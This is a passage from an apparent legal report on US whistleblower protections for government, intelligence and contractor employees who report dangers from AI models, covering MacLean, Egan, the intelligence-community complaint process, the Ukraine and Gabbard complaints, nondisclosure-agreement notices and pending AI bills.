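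Roberts also argued that it would be odd if any agency could achieve with a regulation what the other exclusion requires an order from the President to do. More importantly, if regulations were enough, an agency could exempt itself from the Act by banning all whistleblowing in its own rules. Congress had passed the Act because it did not trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers.

The government offered two compromises, under which the Court would count a regulation as law only if it had the "force and effect of law", or only if Congress had expressly told an agency to issue it. Roberts doubted that Congress would have hidden a distinction as obscure as the first in a single word. The government could not find one statute, case or dictionary that used "law" in the second sense, and it had told the appeals court that the word meant a statute in this provision.

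The government's other main argument was that the 2002 statute itself prohibited the disclosure. Roberts replied that the statute "does not prohibit anything". It authorised the TSA to create prohibitions and left the agency considerable discretion over what to cover. The government inadvertently illustrated this discretion when it accepted that the statute did not require the TSA to stop an employee from saying that marshals would be absent from important flights, so long as the employee did not name the flights. The TSA had to decide whether to prohibit such statements.

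The government also cited a 1975 case under the Freedom of Information Act, in which the Court had let an agency withhold records despite its wide discretion. Roberts distinguished between information that a statute *exempts* from compulsory release and information that a statute *prohibits* anyone from disclosing. Exempt records remain exempt even if the agency chooses to release them. But the ban on disclosing MacLean's information did not exist until the TSA imposed it.

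The Court left the board to decide whether MacLean had reasonably believed that the cancellations were dangerous or illegal. The TSA gave him his job back later that year.

### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed that a regulation was not "law" but thought the 2002 statute was enough. Congress had written that the TSA "shall" issue regulations prohibiting harmful disclosures, and "shall" normally means "must". In her view, Congress had already imposed the ban, and the agency could decide only which information it covered. Congress cannot list every sensitive document in advance, so it often has to leave that to an agency.

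Sotomayor's best evidence was a 1978 Senate report on the original whistleblower provision. The report gave only two examples of statutes that would remove protection, and one merely made the Director of Central Intelligence "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods". That statute is more like the TSA's than like an outright ban on disclosure. This point makes the case closer than the seven-to-two vote suggests, and Roberts did not answer it.

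Even so, the majority's rule is easier for an employee to apply. She can look for a statute that prohibits the disclosure, rather than guess whether an instruction to an agency leaves it so much discretion that the statute no longer counts as a ban. Sotomayor complained of "sheer formalism" and noted that Congress could escape the ruling by adding the words "and such disclosures are prohibited" to a statute like the TSA's. Requiring Congress to add those words is a modest burden compared with taking protection away from an employee.

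The majority did not explain how precise a statute must be to prohibit something "specifically". The appeals court had required that a statute either leave no discretion, set particular criteria or name particular types of information. It had held that the TSA's statute also failed this test, but Sotomayor thought the statute would pass.

### What Congress or the President could change

The government warned that protecting MacLean would endanger the public, because any of the TSA's 60,000 employees could decide to release security information without knowing why the agency kept it secret. Roberts called these concerns legitimate but said Congress or the President would have to address them. Congress could make the TSA's prohibitions override the Act, or exempt the whole agency, as it had exempted the CIA and the FBI. The President could prohibit the disclosures by executive order, which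 Roberts said would "undoubtedly" create an exception.

The President's option matters for AI because he can use it without classifying anything. The exclusion covers information that an order requires to be "kept secret", and Roberts accepted that this could include the TSA's unclassified information. The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models, and Executive Order 14409 does not designate it as classified. If the President added a sentence to that order requiring the framework to be kept secret for national defence, the Act would probably no longer protect a federal employee who gave it to a reporter.

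He could not as easily stop her from taking it to Congress or an inspector general. The Act does not exclude any information from reports to inspectors general, and it excludes only some classified information from reports to Congress.

### Which secrecy rules count as "law"

After *MacLean*, agency policies and ordinary agency regulations do not count as "law" that can remove protection from a disclosure. A nondisclosure agreement should not count either, since it is even less like a statute than a regulation is. But several criminal statutes that could apply to AI disclosures do expressly prohibit disclosure, including the section on codes and ciphers and the sections on Restricted Data.

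Section 1905, which protects business secrets in government hands, is a harder case. It specifies what information it covers, but bans only disclosures not "authorized by law". A tester who gave a reporter a company's confidential results could argue that the Whistleblower Protection Act authorised her to do so. The agency would answer that the Act only limits the agency's power to punish her and does not permit the disclosure. That answer is more convincing, so she would be safer taking such results to an inspector general.

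Export controls fall between a statutory ban and the TSA's regulations. Congress has made it a crime to break the Commerce Department's export regulations, but the department decides which technology they cover. An employee could argue that, as in *MacLean*, no disclosure is prohibited until an agency lists what is covered. The government could reply that here Congress itself punishes the disclosure. The government's argument seems stronger, though the Supreme Court's reasoning leaves room for doubt.

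In a February 2026 dispute over grand jury secrecy, some commentators accused whistleblowers of breaking the law by giving grand jury information to Senator Grassley. They relied on memoranda in which the Justice Department said disclosures about prosecutions "are not likely to be protected" by the Act. The Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, defended the whistleblowers in a statement republished by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026).

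Grand jury secrecy comes from a federal rule of criminal procedure. Congress enacted much of the rule's wording directly in 1977, so the case for treating it as "law" is stronger than it was for the TSA's regulations. But the provision on disclosures to Congress has no exclusion for disclosures that a law prohibits. If the information was unclassified and the whistleblowers reasonably believed it showed wrongdoing, the provision's plain wording protects them from retaliation. A judge could still hold them in contempt for breaking the secrecy rule.

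### The notice in federal nondisclosure agreements

Because few employees will know these rules when an agency asks them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, section 2302(b)(13) forbids agencies to use or enforce an agreement that lacks a set notice. The notice states that the agreement does not change employees' existing rights and duties concerning classified information, communications with Congress, reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and other whistleblower protections. It also makes the relevant statutes and executive orders part of the agreement and gives them priority over its other terms.

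In a 2026 letter, Grassley traced the notice to an "anti-gag" amendment that he attached to a spending bill for 1988 and to almost every such bill since. Congress made it permanent in 2012 and, in 2021, added a ban on agreements that restrict employees from giving Congress, the Special Counsel or an inspector general "any information" about a violation of law or a specific danger to the public.

This ban makes no exception for classified information, but the notice preserves every existing duty to protect it. A court would probably reconcile the two by holding that an agreement may repeat existing secrecy duties but not add to them. An agency could then remind its AI testers of the rules on classified findings, but could not make them promise to keep unclassified failures from Congress.

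A related rule in the 2012 law benefits some employees of AI companies. When someone outside the government signs a nondisclosure agreement connected with intelligence work, the government may adapt the terms, but the agreement must forbid unauthorised disclosure of classified information. It must also make clear that it does not bar disclosures to Congress, or to an authorised official of an executive agency or the Justice Department, that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law", as long as they protect sources and methods. The clause does not help an engineer who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

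#### The government-wide form proposed in May 2026

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management published a draft *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) for new and existing federal employees. Each agency would decide whether to require it, according to News From The States. The office said the form would only document existing duties and would not override whistleblower protections.

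In a letter from the Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen, senators who opposed the form objected that it defined confidential information to include virtually anything non-public about an agency's operations, staff, purchasing or deliberations. They feared that employees would no longer know what they could tell Congress. In a speech published by Capitol Releases (2026), Grassley said the draft omitted part of the required notice, including the reference to the Office of Special Counsel, and put the notice at the beginning, while other government forms put it at the end, where employees sign.

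If Grassley is right about the missing text, an agency that used the form would violate section 2302(b)(13), whatever the form's drafters intended. An employee who signed it would keep her rights under section 2302(b)(8), but a tester who feared for her job might read "confidential" and stay silent about an unclassified result she was entitled to report.

#### The Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026

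Government corporations, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, may not punish employees for protected disclosures, but they are exempt from the rule on nondisclosure agreements. Their employees can therefore have the right to report wrongdoing and still sign an agreement that doesn't mention that right.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 16 March 2026 to close this gap. Its only substantive sentence would extend section 2302(b)(13) to these corporations, which number 26 according to his office's *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*. The bill went to the homeland security and governmental affairs committee. It would not require private AI companies to put a notice in their agreements.

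### What the Great American AI Act draft would borrow

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would protect reports of violations of federal AI law and "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b). The recipients would be the same as in S. 1792.

Suppose the engineer's company is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, and the release would break no law. She sends her unclassified test results to a Member of Congress. She cannot report an "AI violation", but her results may show a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which paragraph (8) covers. If they do, the reference to paragraph (8) would protect her. The reference would be less useful if she feared that foreign spies could steal the model, because paragraph (8), unlike S. 1792, does not mention dangers to national security.

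The reference to paragraph (9) could add a protection that S. 1792 lacks, for an employee who refuses an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation. If a manager told the engineer to mishandle a classified assessment, she could refuse and claim protection. But she would apparently have to be right that obeying would break the law, because paragraph (9), unlike the amendment that AIWI and CARMA propose, does not mention reasonable belief.

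#### Whether paragraph (8) can apply to a private company

The company would first argue that no private employee can make a disclosure "under" paragraph (8), because that paragraph covers only federal employees and applicants. A judge would probably reject this argument and read the reference as incorporating the subjects and conditions of the federal law, because courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute with no effect.

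The company would then point to the test for reasonable belief, which for the purposes of paragraph (8) is whether an observer could conclude that "the actions of the Government" show wrongdoing or danger. The company could argue that the draft therefore protects the engineer only when she reports on an agency, not on her employer. The draft's stated purpose of protecting AI whistleblowers counts against this argument, but its sponsors could easily have prevented the argument by naming companies in the text.

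The safety tester's job could also make her case harder to win, because section 2302(f) sets a stricter burden of proof for federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. They must prove that the agency acted in reprisal, while other employees need only show that the disclosure contributed to their treatment. Grassley has a separate bill to remove this extra burden. The draft does not refer to section 2302(f), and it takes its own burdens of proof from the aviation safety law. The tester should therefore face the ordinary burden, though her company might claim that the draft's reference to the federal employee law brings in the stricter one.

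#### Classified information and the two uses of "lawful"

If the reference brings in paragraph (8)'s conditions along with its subjects, the engineer's protection would depend on what she was reporting. Suppose a classified NSA assessment shows that her company's planned release would be dangerous but legal. She could not rely on the reference if she gave the assessment to a Member of Congress, because an intelligence agency classified it. If the assessment instead showed a violation of federal AI law, the draft would protect her without the reference, as long as giving the assessment to the Member was a "lawful act". Congress and the executive branch have long disputed whether such disclosures are lawful.

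The same would be true of reports to regulators, because the Act broadly protects classified disclosures only when they are made to inspectors general, the Special Counsel or designated agency employees. The draft would borrow the Act but does not name any of these recipients, so it would leave out the Act's best channels for classified information.

The hardest question is whether the draft would also adopt the rule from *MacLean*. Suppose the Commerce Department shares unclassified test results with AI companies and issues a regulation forbidding their employees to disclose them. The engineer sends the results to a congressional committee. Under *MacLean*, the regulation does not count as a "law" that prohibits her disclosure. But the draft requires a "lawful disclosure" made by a "lawful act", and the company would argue that breaking a binding regulation is unlawful.

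She could answer with Roberts's own reasoning. The draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law "as well as any related rules and regulations", so the drafters mentioned regulations when they wanted to include them. That argument is reasonable, but "lawful" is a broader word than "law" and ordinarily means complying with all binding rules. A court could side with the company without contradicting *MacLean*. The engineer would then have less protection under this provision than MacLean had under the Whistleblower Protection Act, even though the provision refers to that Act.

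The draft also would not protect her if she called a reporter, as MacLean did. Paragraph (8) protects some disclosures to the press, but the draft protects only disclosures to the people and bodies it lists.

Later improvements to the federal law might not help her either. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a statute referring to another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. Congress has amended section 2302 repeatedly, and if it does so again, private AI employees could be left with the old version. The sponsors released the draft for public comment before any formal introduction, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, so they can still replace the reference with a list of the dangers that an AI employee may report.

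## Complaints from inside the intelligence agencies

The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the main intelligence agencies, so Congress created a separate system for their staff. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them a way to take classified complaints to Congress but did not protect them from retaliation. Congress added that protection in 2014 and left the executive branch to enforce it.

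Employees of intelligence contractors can use the system too, so it covers some AI company staff.

### Which complaints qualify

Three parallel sections of the U.S. Code now contain the 1998 procedure. One covers the CIA. Another, *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, mainly covers the defence intelligence agencies and the FBI. The third, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, lets staff from any intelligence agency take complaints to a central inspector general, whose office Congress created in 2010. This inspector general works under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies.

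The procedure is only for an "urgent concern". In the central inspector general's statute, this means one of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and not a disagreement about policy;
- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding of information from Congress, about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity;
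- retaliation, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern.

The engineer's complaint that her managers are ignoring an NSA finding would probably not qualify, because it concerns a private company's decision, not a federal intelligence activity. She would have a better case if she learned that NSA officials had altered the finding to please the company or had lied to Congress about it. Even then, the officials could argue that measuring a commercial model's hacking ability is not an intelligence activity.

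The procedure is open only to employees of intelligence agencies, people on loan to them and employees of their contractors. Former employees can complain about events from their time in the job. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes a recent case in which someone alleged that a defence contractor had used top secret information in products that it sold to foreign militaries as unclassified. The complainant's employer did not qualify, so the inspector general could not consider whether the concern was urgent. The office passed the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. If an AI company receives NSA findings through the voluntary framework but has no intelligence contract, its employees would probably be ineligible too.

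### From the inspector general to the committees

A complaint to the central inspector general goes through these steps:

1. The employee submits the complaint in writing. If that is not feasible, the inspector general must write down her spoken account.
2. The inspector general decides whether the complaint is an urgent concern and whether it appears credible. The credibility decision is due within 14 days of the employee confirming that she intends to report to Congress.
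3. If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Director may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first give the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice of her plan. She must then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to contact them securely.

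The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it. At any time after filing a complaint, the employee may tell the committees' members and staff that she filed it and when.

The statute does not let the Director veto a complaint, but an employee who goes to the committees herself needs the Director's instructions, and there is no deadline for providing them. The complaint may also be about the Director, and the central inspector general's statute provides no substitute for a Director with a conflict of interest. Under the parallel statute for the defence agencies, an agency head with a conflict can return a complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director. The employee cannot easily ask a judge to step in either, because the Director's and inspector general's actions under the procedure are not subject to judicial review.

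The statute is unclear about complaints that do not appear credible. The inspector general must send the Director "a notice of that determination, together with the complaint". Read literally, this requirement covers unfavourable decisions too, so the Director would have to forward even a doubtful complaint within seven days. The inspector general's office reads the statute more narrowly, and its flow chart shows only credible complaints going to the Director. If the inspector general decides that a complaint is not an urgent concern, the office treats the procedure as finished.

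Few complaints reach Congress, and none of the seven that the inspector general's office received between October 2025 and March 2026 had done so. The inspector general decided that three were not urgent and that two came from ineligible complainants. One complainant withdrew, and one complaint was still open.

### Retaliation at work

The 2014 ban on retaliation is in section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It forbids officials to fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee of an intelligence agency for a disclosure that is both "lawful" and made to a listed recipient. The list includes the Director, the relevant inspectors general, the employee's chain of command, the two intelligence committees and those committees' members. It does not include other Members of Congress or the press.

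Section 3234 protects reports on more subjects than the urgent-concern procedure does. The employee must reasonably believe that her information shows an abuse of authority, mismanagement, a breach of federal law, a gross waste of funds or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2018 Congress extended the section to contractors' employees, who may also report to responsible supervisors at their own company. (The general whistleblower laws for contractors exclude much intelligence work.)

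Suppose the engineer's company is adapting a model for the NSA, and she discovers that it gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus. This may not count as an "urgent concern", because the danger comes from the model, not the agency's work. But section 3234 should protect her if she tells the NSA's inspector general through a secure channel. The company could not fire her for the report, even if an NSA official asked it to, unless the official had the authority to order her dismissal and left the company no choice.

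The section gives employees no right to sue and requires the President to provide for its enforcement. An employee must first use her own agency's complaint process. If she loses, she can ask the central inspector general for an external review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency give her her job back, but the agency's head makes the final decision.

In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general's office received five new requests for panels and closed three. It was still evaluating 28. At that rate, it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even with no new requests. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government misconduct, says the rules make the protections exceedingly hard to use.

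The ban in Section 3234 also does not apply if the agency dismisses the employee under certain special national security powers and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

### Losing a clearance

An agency may be able to punish a whistleblower by revoking her security clearance instead of firing her. She can then no longer do a job that requires a clearance, and her employer can dismiss her for a reason that sounds neutral.

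Section 3341(j) of Title 50, which Congress also added in 2014, forbids officials to revoke or deny a security clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. It covers employees throughout the government and, since 2018, contractors' employees. An employee generally has 90 days to appeal within the agency that made the decision, and can then ask for an external panel to review the case. The section does not provide for judicial review, and the special dismissal powers override it too.

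Because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts rarely fill this gap. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons.

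The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review whether Egan deserved a clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that deciding whom to trust with secrets requires predicting how a person will behave, and that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess that prediction. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures and whether it could feasibly have transferred Egan.

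Lower courts have applied the Egan decision to whistleblowers, although Egan himself was not one. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to consider an employee's claim that the department had suspended his clearance because he had reported wrongdoing. To decide such a claim, a judge would normally have to ask whether the agency would have suspended the clearance anyway, which would be hard to answer without assessing how much of a security risk the employee posed.

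Under *Egan*, Congress could try to provide for judicial review of retaliatory revocations. Blackmun wrote that courts have been reluctant to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The executive branch would probably argue that such a provision was unconstitutional. Congress chose not to include one in section 3341(j).

Constitutional claims against clearance revocations sometimes succeed. In a single 2025 memorandum, President Trump revoked the clearances of a list of named people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers for decades. Zaid sued in May, alleging violations of the First Amendment and due process (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*). In December a judge ordered the government to reinstate his clearance and called the revocation "retribution" (Bloomberg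 Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The government appealed the following month (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance*, 2026). An employee whose agency revokes her clearance after an ordinary individual review would find it much harder to win.

The threat to an AI company's employee may come from the company. Suppose an engineer reports a danger to Congress, and her managers tell the NSA that she is careless with classified papers. The agency suspends her access, and the company dismisses her because she can't do her job without it. If S. 1792 were law, she could sue the company, but the court probably could not review whether the NSA was right to suspend her. She would have to show that the company had reported her to punish her, which would be difficult because companies with cleared staff must report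 genuine security concerns. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court allowed a comparable discrimination claim against the FBI only if colleagues had knowingly reported false information.

### Whether Congress needs the President's permission

The 1998 procedure was a compromise in an older argument over whether an employee may give Congress classified information without the executive branch's approval.

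The executive branch argues that the President controls national security secrets because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. It relies heavily on a passage in *Egan* stating that this authority "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that a bill allowing employees to take classified information to Congress without authorisation would be unconstitutional. When President Clinton signed the procedure into law that year, he said it did not limit his authority to control what classified information Congress received. A practical argument is that an individual employee may not know which source a document could expose, and that if every employee could decide alone, no one would be responsible for weighing the risk.

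Congress replies that it cannot oversee secret programmes if the officials who run them decide what it learns. The Constitution gives Congress power to fund and regulate the armed forces, and Congress has itself passed laws on what must stay secret, including the rules on Restricted Data. A 1912 law, the Lloyd–La Follette Act, bars interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. In the 1998 Act, Congress declared that it has a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the intelligence agencies and that no law requires employees to get permission before reporting it to the intelligence committees. Congress described the Act's procedure as an additional one, so in its view employees could still go to the committees directly.

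In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Senator Grassley's anti-gag amendment unconstitutionally intruded on the President's control of secrets. A trial judge had struck the amendment down on that ground. The Court set aside his ruling and told him to avoid the constitutional question if he could.

The claim that the President alone controls classified information looks too broad, since Congress has legislated on secrecy for more than a century and *Egan* itself allowed for Congress to provide otherwise. But that doesn't mean every employee may choose which Member to tell, and how. The intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, so an employee who goes to them has a much better argument than one who contacts a Member at random, though she would still risk prosecution by testing it. Section 3234 doesn't resolve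 whether her disclosure is legal, because it protects only employees who "lawfully" disclose information to Congress.

### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to the central inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The employee kept the complaint unclassified as far as possible and put classified details in a separate enclosure. Atkinson found that the complaint was urgent and appeared credible, and he sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, the last day allowed.

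Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. Instead, he consulted White House lawyers and the Justice Department. The department concluded that he did not have to forward it, because a President's conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. It released a public version of its opinion, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), on 24 September. Atkinson disagreed, arguing that the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. Dozens of other inspectors general later objected that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers.

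Atkinson had told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Once news reports began to describe it, the administration relented and gave the committees the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. Maguire testified the next day that he had followed the law, that the complaint had raised unusual questions of executive privilege (a President's power to keep some communications confidential), and that the whistleblower had acted in good faith. Trump maintained that his call had been proper. The House impeached him in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later, saying that he no longer had full confidence in him.

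In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) describes. Congress also broadened the definition. In 2019 an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director of National Intelligence, but it can now relate to any federal intelligence activity. The Justice Department could no longer overrule an inspector general as it did in 2019, though an inspector general who agreed with the department could still decide alone that a complaint was not an urgent concern.

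### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next major dispute was over security instructions from Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. An intelligence employee's complaint about Gabbard and her office alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. According to the Associated Press' *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026), several newspapers reported that the complaint arose from an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals mentioned someone close to President Trump. The AP could not immediately confirm those reports.

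| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completes the complaint |
| 4 June | Acting inspector general Tamara Johnson finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible |
| 6 June | The employee asks to go to the committees directly, and Johnson's office requests Gabbard's security instructions |
| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
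| 21 November | The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard to repeat the request |
| 4 December | The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, raises the matter with Gabbard in person |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves the delivery of the complaint to a small group of lawmakers |
| 2 February | Fox takes it to Congress |

The lawmakers were the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the intelligence committees. They could read the complaint but had to return it. By then, almost eight months had passed since the employee asked for instructions.

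Gabbard denied wrongdoing. In a social media post that Martina quotes in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*, she said that the 21-day limit (the inspector general's 14 days plus the Director's seven) applied only to complaints that were both urgent and apparently credible. She also said nobody had told her before 4 December that she needed to provide instructions, and that she then took "immediate action". Her office blamed the delay on a long legal review and the autumn government shutdown, according to the Associated Press's *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026).

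CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* describes a letter from Fox to Congress that supports parts of Gabbard's account. The letter describes trouble getting clearance for her own lawyers to read the complaint, and a change of general counsel. Fox, a former Gabbard aide, wrote that he would probably not have found the matter urgent himself. The Republican chairman of the House committee agreed that the complaint was not credible and called the coverage a smear.

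In a February letter published by Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, the employee's lawyers accused Gabbard of deliberately obstructing their client. They also said the employee had learned of Johnson's second finding only from Fox's letter, almost eight months later, although the statute requires notice within three days.

Under the inspector general's reading of the statute, Gabbard is right about the 21 days. But this does not excuse the missing instructions, because the employee's right to approach the committees directly exists for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible. Her account of when she learned of the request is also open to question, because the lawyers addressed their 21 November letter to her, though they sent it through the inspector general. After 4 December, approval took another 57 days, during which White House lawyers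 considered claiming executive privilege.

The dispute continued after the Gang of Eight received the complaint. When Andrew Bakaj, one of the employee's lawyers, offered to brief lawmakers, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, even inadvertently. The general counsel argued that the office had met its duties to Congress and that the employee could tell lawmakers only that a complaint existed. Whistleblower Aid replied that the right to mention a complaint is separate from the right to submit its contents. The statute's wording supports Whistleblower Aid. But the general counsel was correct that the law set no deadline for the instructions, and without them the employee had no safe way to speak.

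The lawyers threatened to sue. They would have had to overcome the ban on judicial review, perhaps by arguing that it covers the Director's actions but not a failure to act. A court might reject that distinction, because federal administrative law usually treats a failure to act as a kind of action.

On 24 February the senior Democrats on the two committees wrote to Gabbard that the employee still had no instructions. They added that her office was withholding the underlying intelligence report by citing executive privilege, a claim they called unprecedented (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard left office in June (Bolt, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*, 2026).

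The allegations may well have been weak, but the delay should still alarm an AI employee with urgent evidence, because developers can test and release a new model in far less than eight months.

### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a remedy three months later. Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would give the Director seven days after receiving the employee's statement to provide security instructions. If the Director missed the deadline, the employee could contact the committees without the instructions. Under this rule, the employee in the Gabbard case could have approached the committees in mid-June 2025.

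The section would amend the statutes for the central inspector general and the CIA, but not the parallel statute for the defence agencies and the FBI, which has the same requirement and no deadline. An NSA employee could avoid the problem by going to the central inspector general instead of the Pentagon's.

More seriously, section 306 removes the need for instructions but does not set out how to deliver a secret safely without them, or state that doing so is lawful. An employee whose Director stayed silent would still have to find a cleared recipient and a secure room, and could still receive a letter warning of prosecution. The drafters could fix this by letting the inspector general or the committees' own security officers give the instructions once the seven days had passed.

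The bill also has eleven sections on AI, covering subjects such as the use of AI in choosing military targets, the work of the NSA's AI Security Center and the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. None of their headings mentions whistleblowers. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. Congress has often passed intelligence bills as part of the annual defence bill, to which Senators Grassley and Coons want to add their AI whistleblower amendment.

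## Employees of defence and civilian contractors

AI companies also sell to parts of the government that do no intelligence work, and two statutes bar those contractors from punishing staff who report wrongdoing or danger. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.900 Scope of subpart*, section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to contractors of the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and section 4712 of Title 41 applies to those of most other agencies. An engineer at an AI company may therefore already have some of the protection that S. 1792 would give her.

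### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

In 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Anthropic was not among the eight, and in October it was still in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of its Claude models.

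The legal form of such agreements could affect whether a whistleblower is protected. OpenAI and Anthropic received their 2025 awards as "other transactions", agreements that Congress lets the Pentagon use for prototypes and that are exempt from many of the rules on ordinary contracts. Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency". A company with only an other transaction could argue that it is not a contractor and that its staff have no rights under the section. An employee would answer that a binding agreement to do paid work for the Pentagon is a contract in the ordinary sense. The employee's reading seems better, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by adding other transactions to the definition.

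### What an employee may report

Both statutes protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, the employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
- a gross waste of federal funds;
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant;
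- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Only the last of these has no stated connection to federal contracts, grants or money, and neither statute requires the employee to work on a federal contract herself. If one division of a company sells software to the Navy, an engineer who builds the company's consumer chatbot in another division might therefore be protected when she reports that the chatbot helps people make poisons. The company would argue that Congress was regulating procurement and meant only dangers that arise from federal work. The wording favours the engineer, but a court might hesitate to apply it that broadly.

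Dangers to national security are not on the list of protected disclosures. If an employee reports that foreign spies could steal the company's models, she has to show that the security lapse breaks a rule related to a contract. S. 1792 would protect her report whether or not the lapse broke such a rule.

A contractor's employee may report to a Member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress), the federal employees who oversee the contract, an authorised law enforcement official, or a court or grand jury. Within the company, she may report to anyone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, which would not always include her own supervisor. Unlike S. 1792, this list includes inspectors general, but neither includes the press.

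An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, compared with 90 days under the procedure that S. 1792 borrows. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate the employee, with back pay and legal costs. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof favour the employee as they would under S. 1792.

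In October 2026, a former employee of a defence contractor won $1.2 million in a Colorado federal court for wrongful discharge and violations of the defence statute (Dupont, 2026, *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says*).

### Intelligence work and classified information

Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies. The statutes also do not apply to a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if the disclosure "relates to an activity of an element of the intelligence community", or if the employee learned the information while providing services to such an agency. Half of the country's 18 intelligence agencies are inside the Defense Department, so a company's military contract may be an intelligence contract.

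This exclusion depends on the content of the disclosure and applies even if the information is not secret. An engineer who finds a danger in an unclassified test while adapting a model for the NSA cannot use section 4701. She has to rely on section 3234, which bans retaliation in intelligence work but gives her no right to sue.

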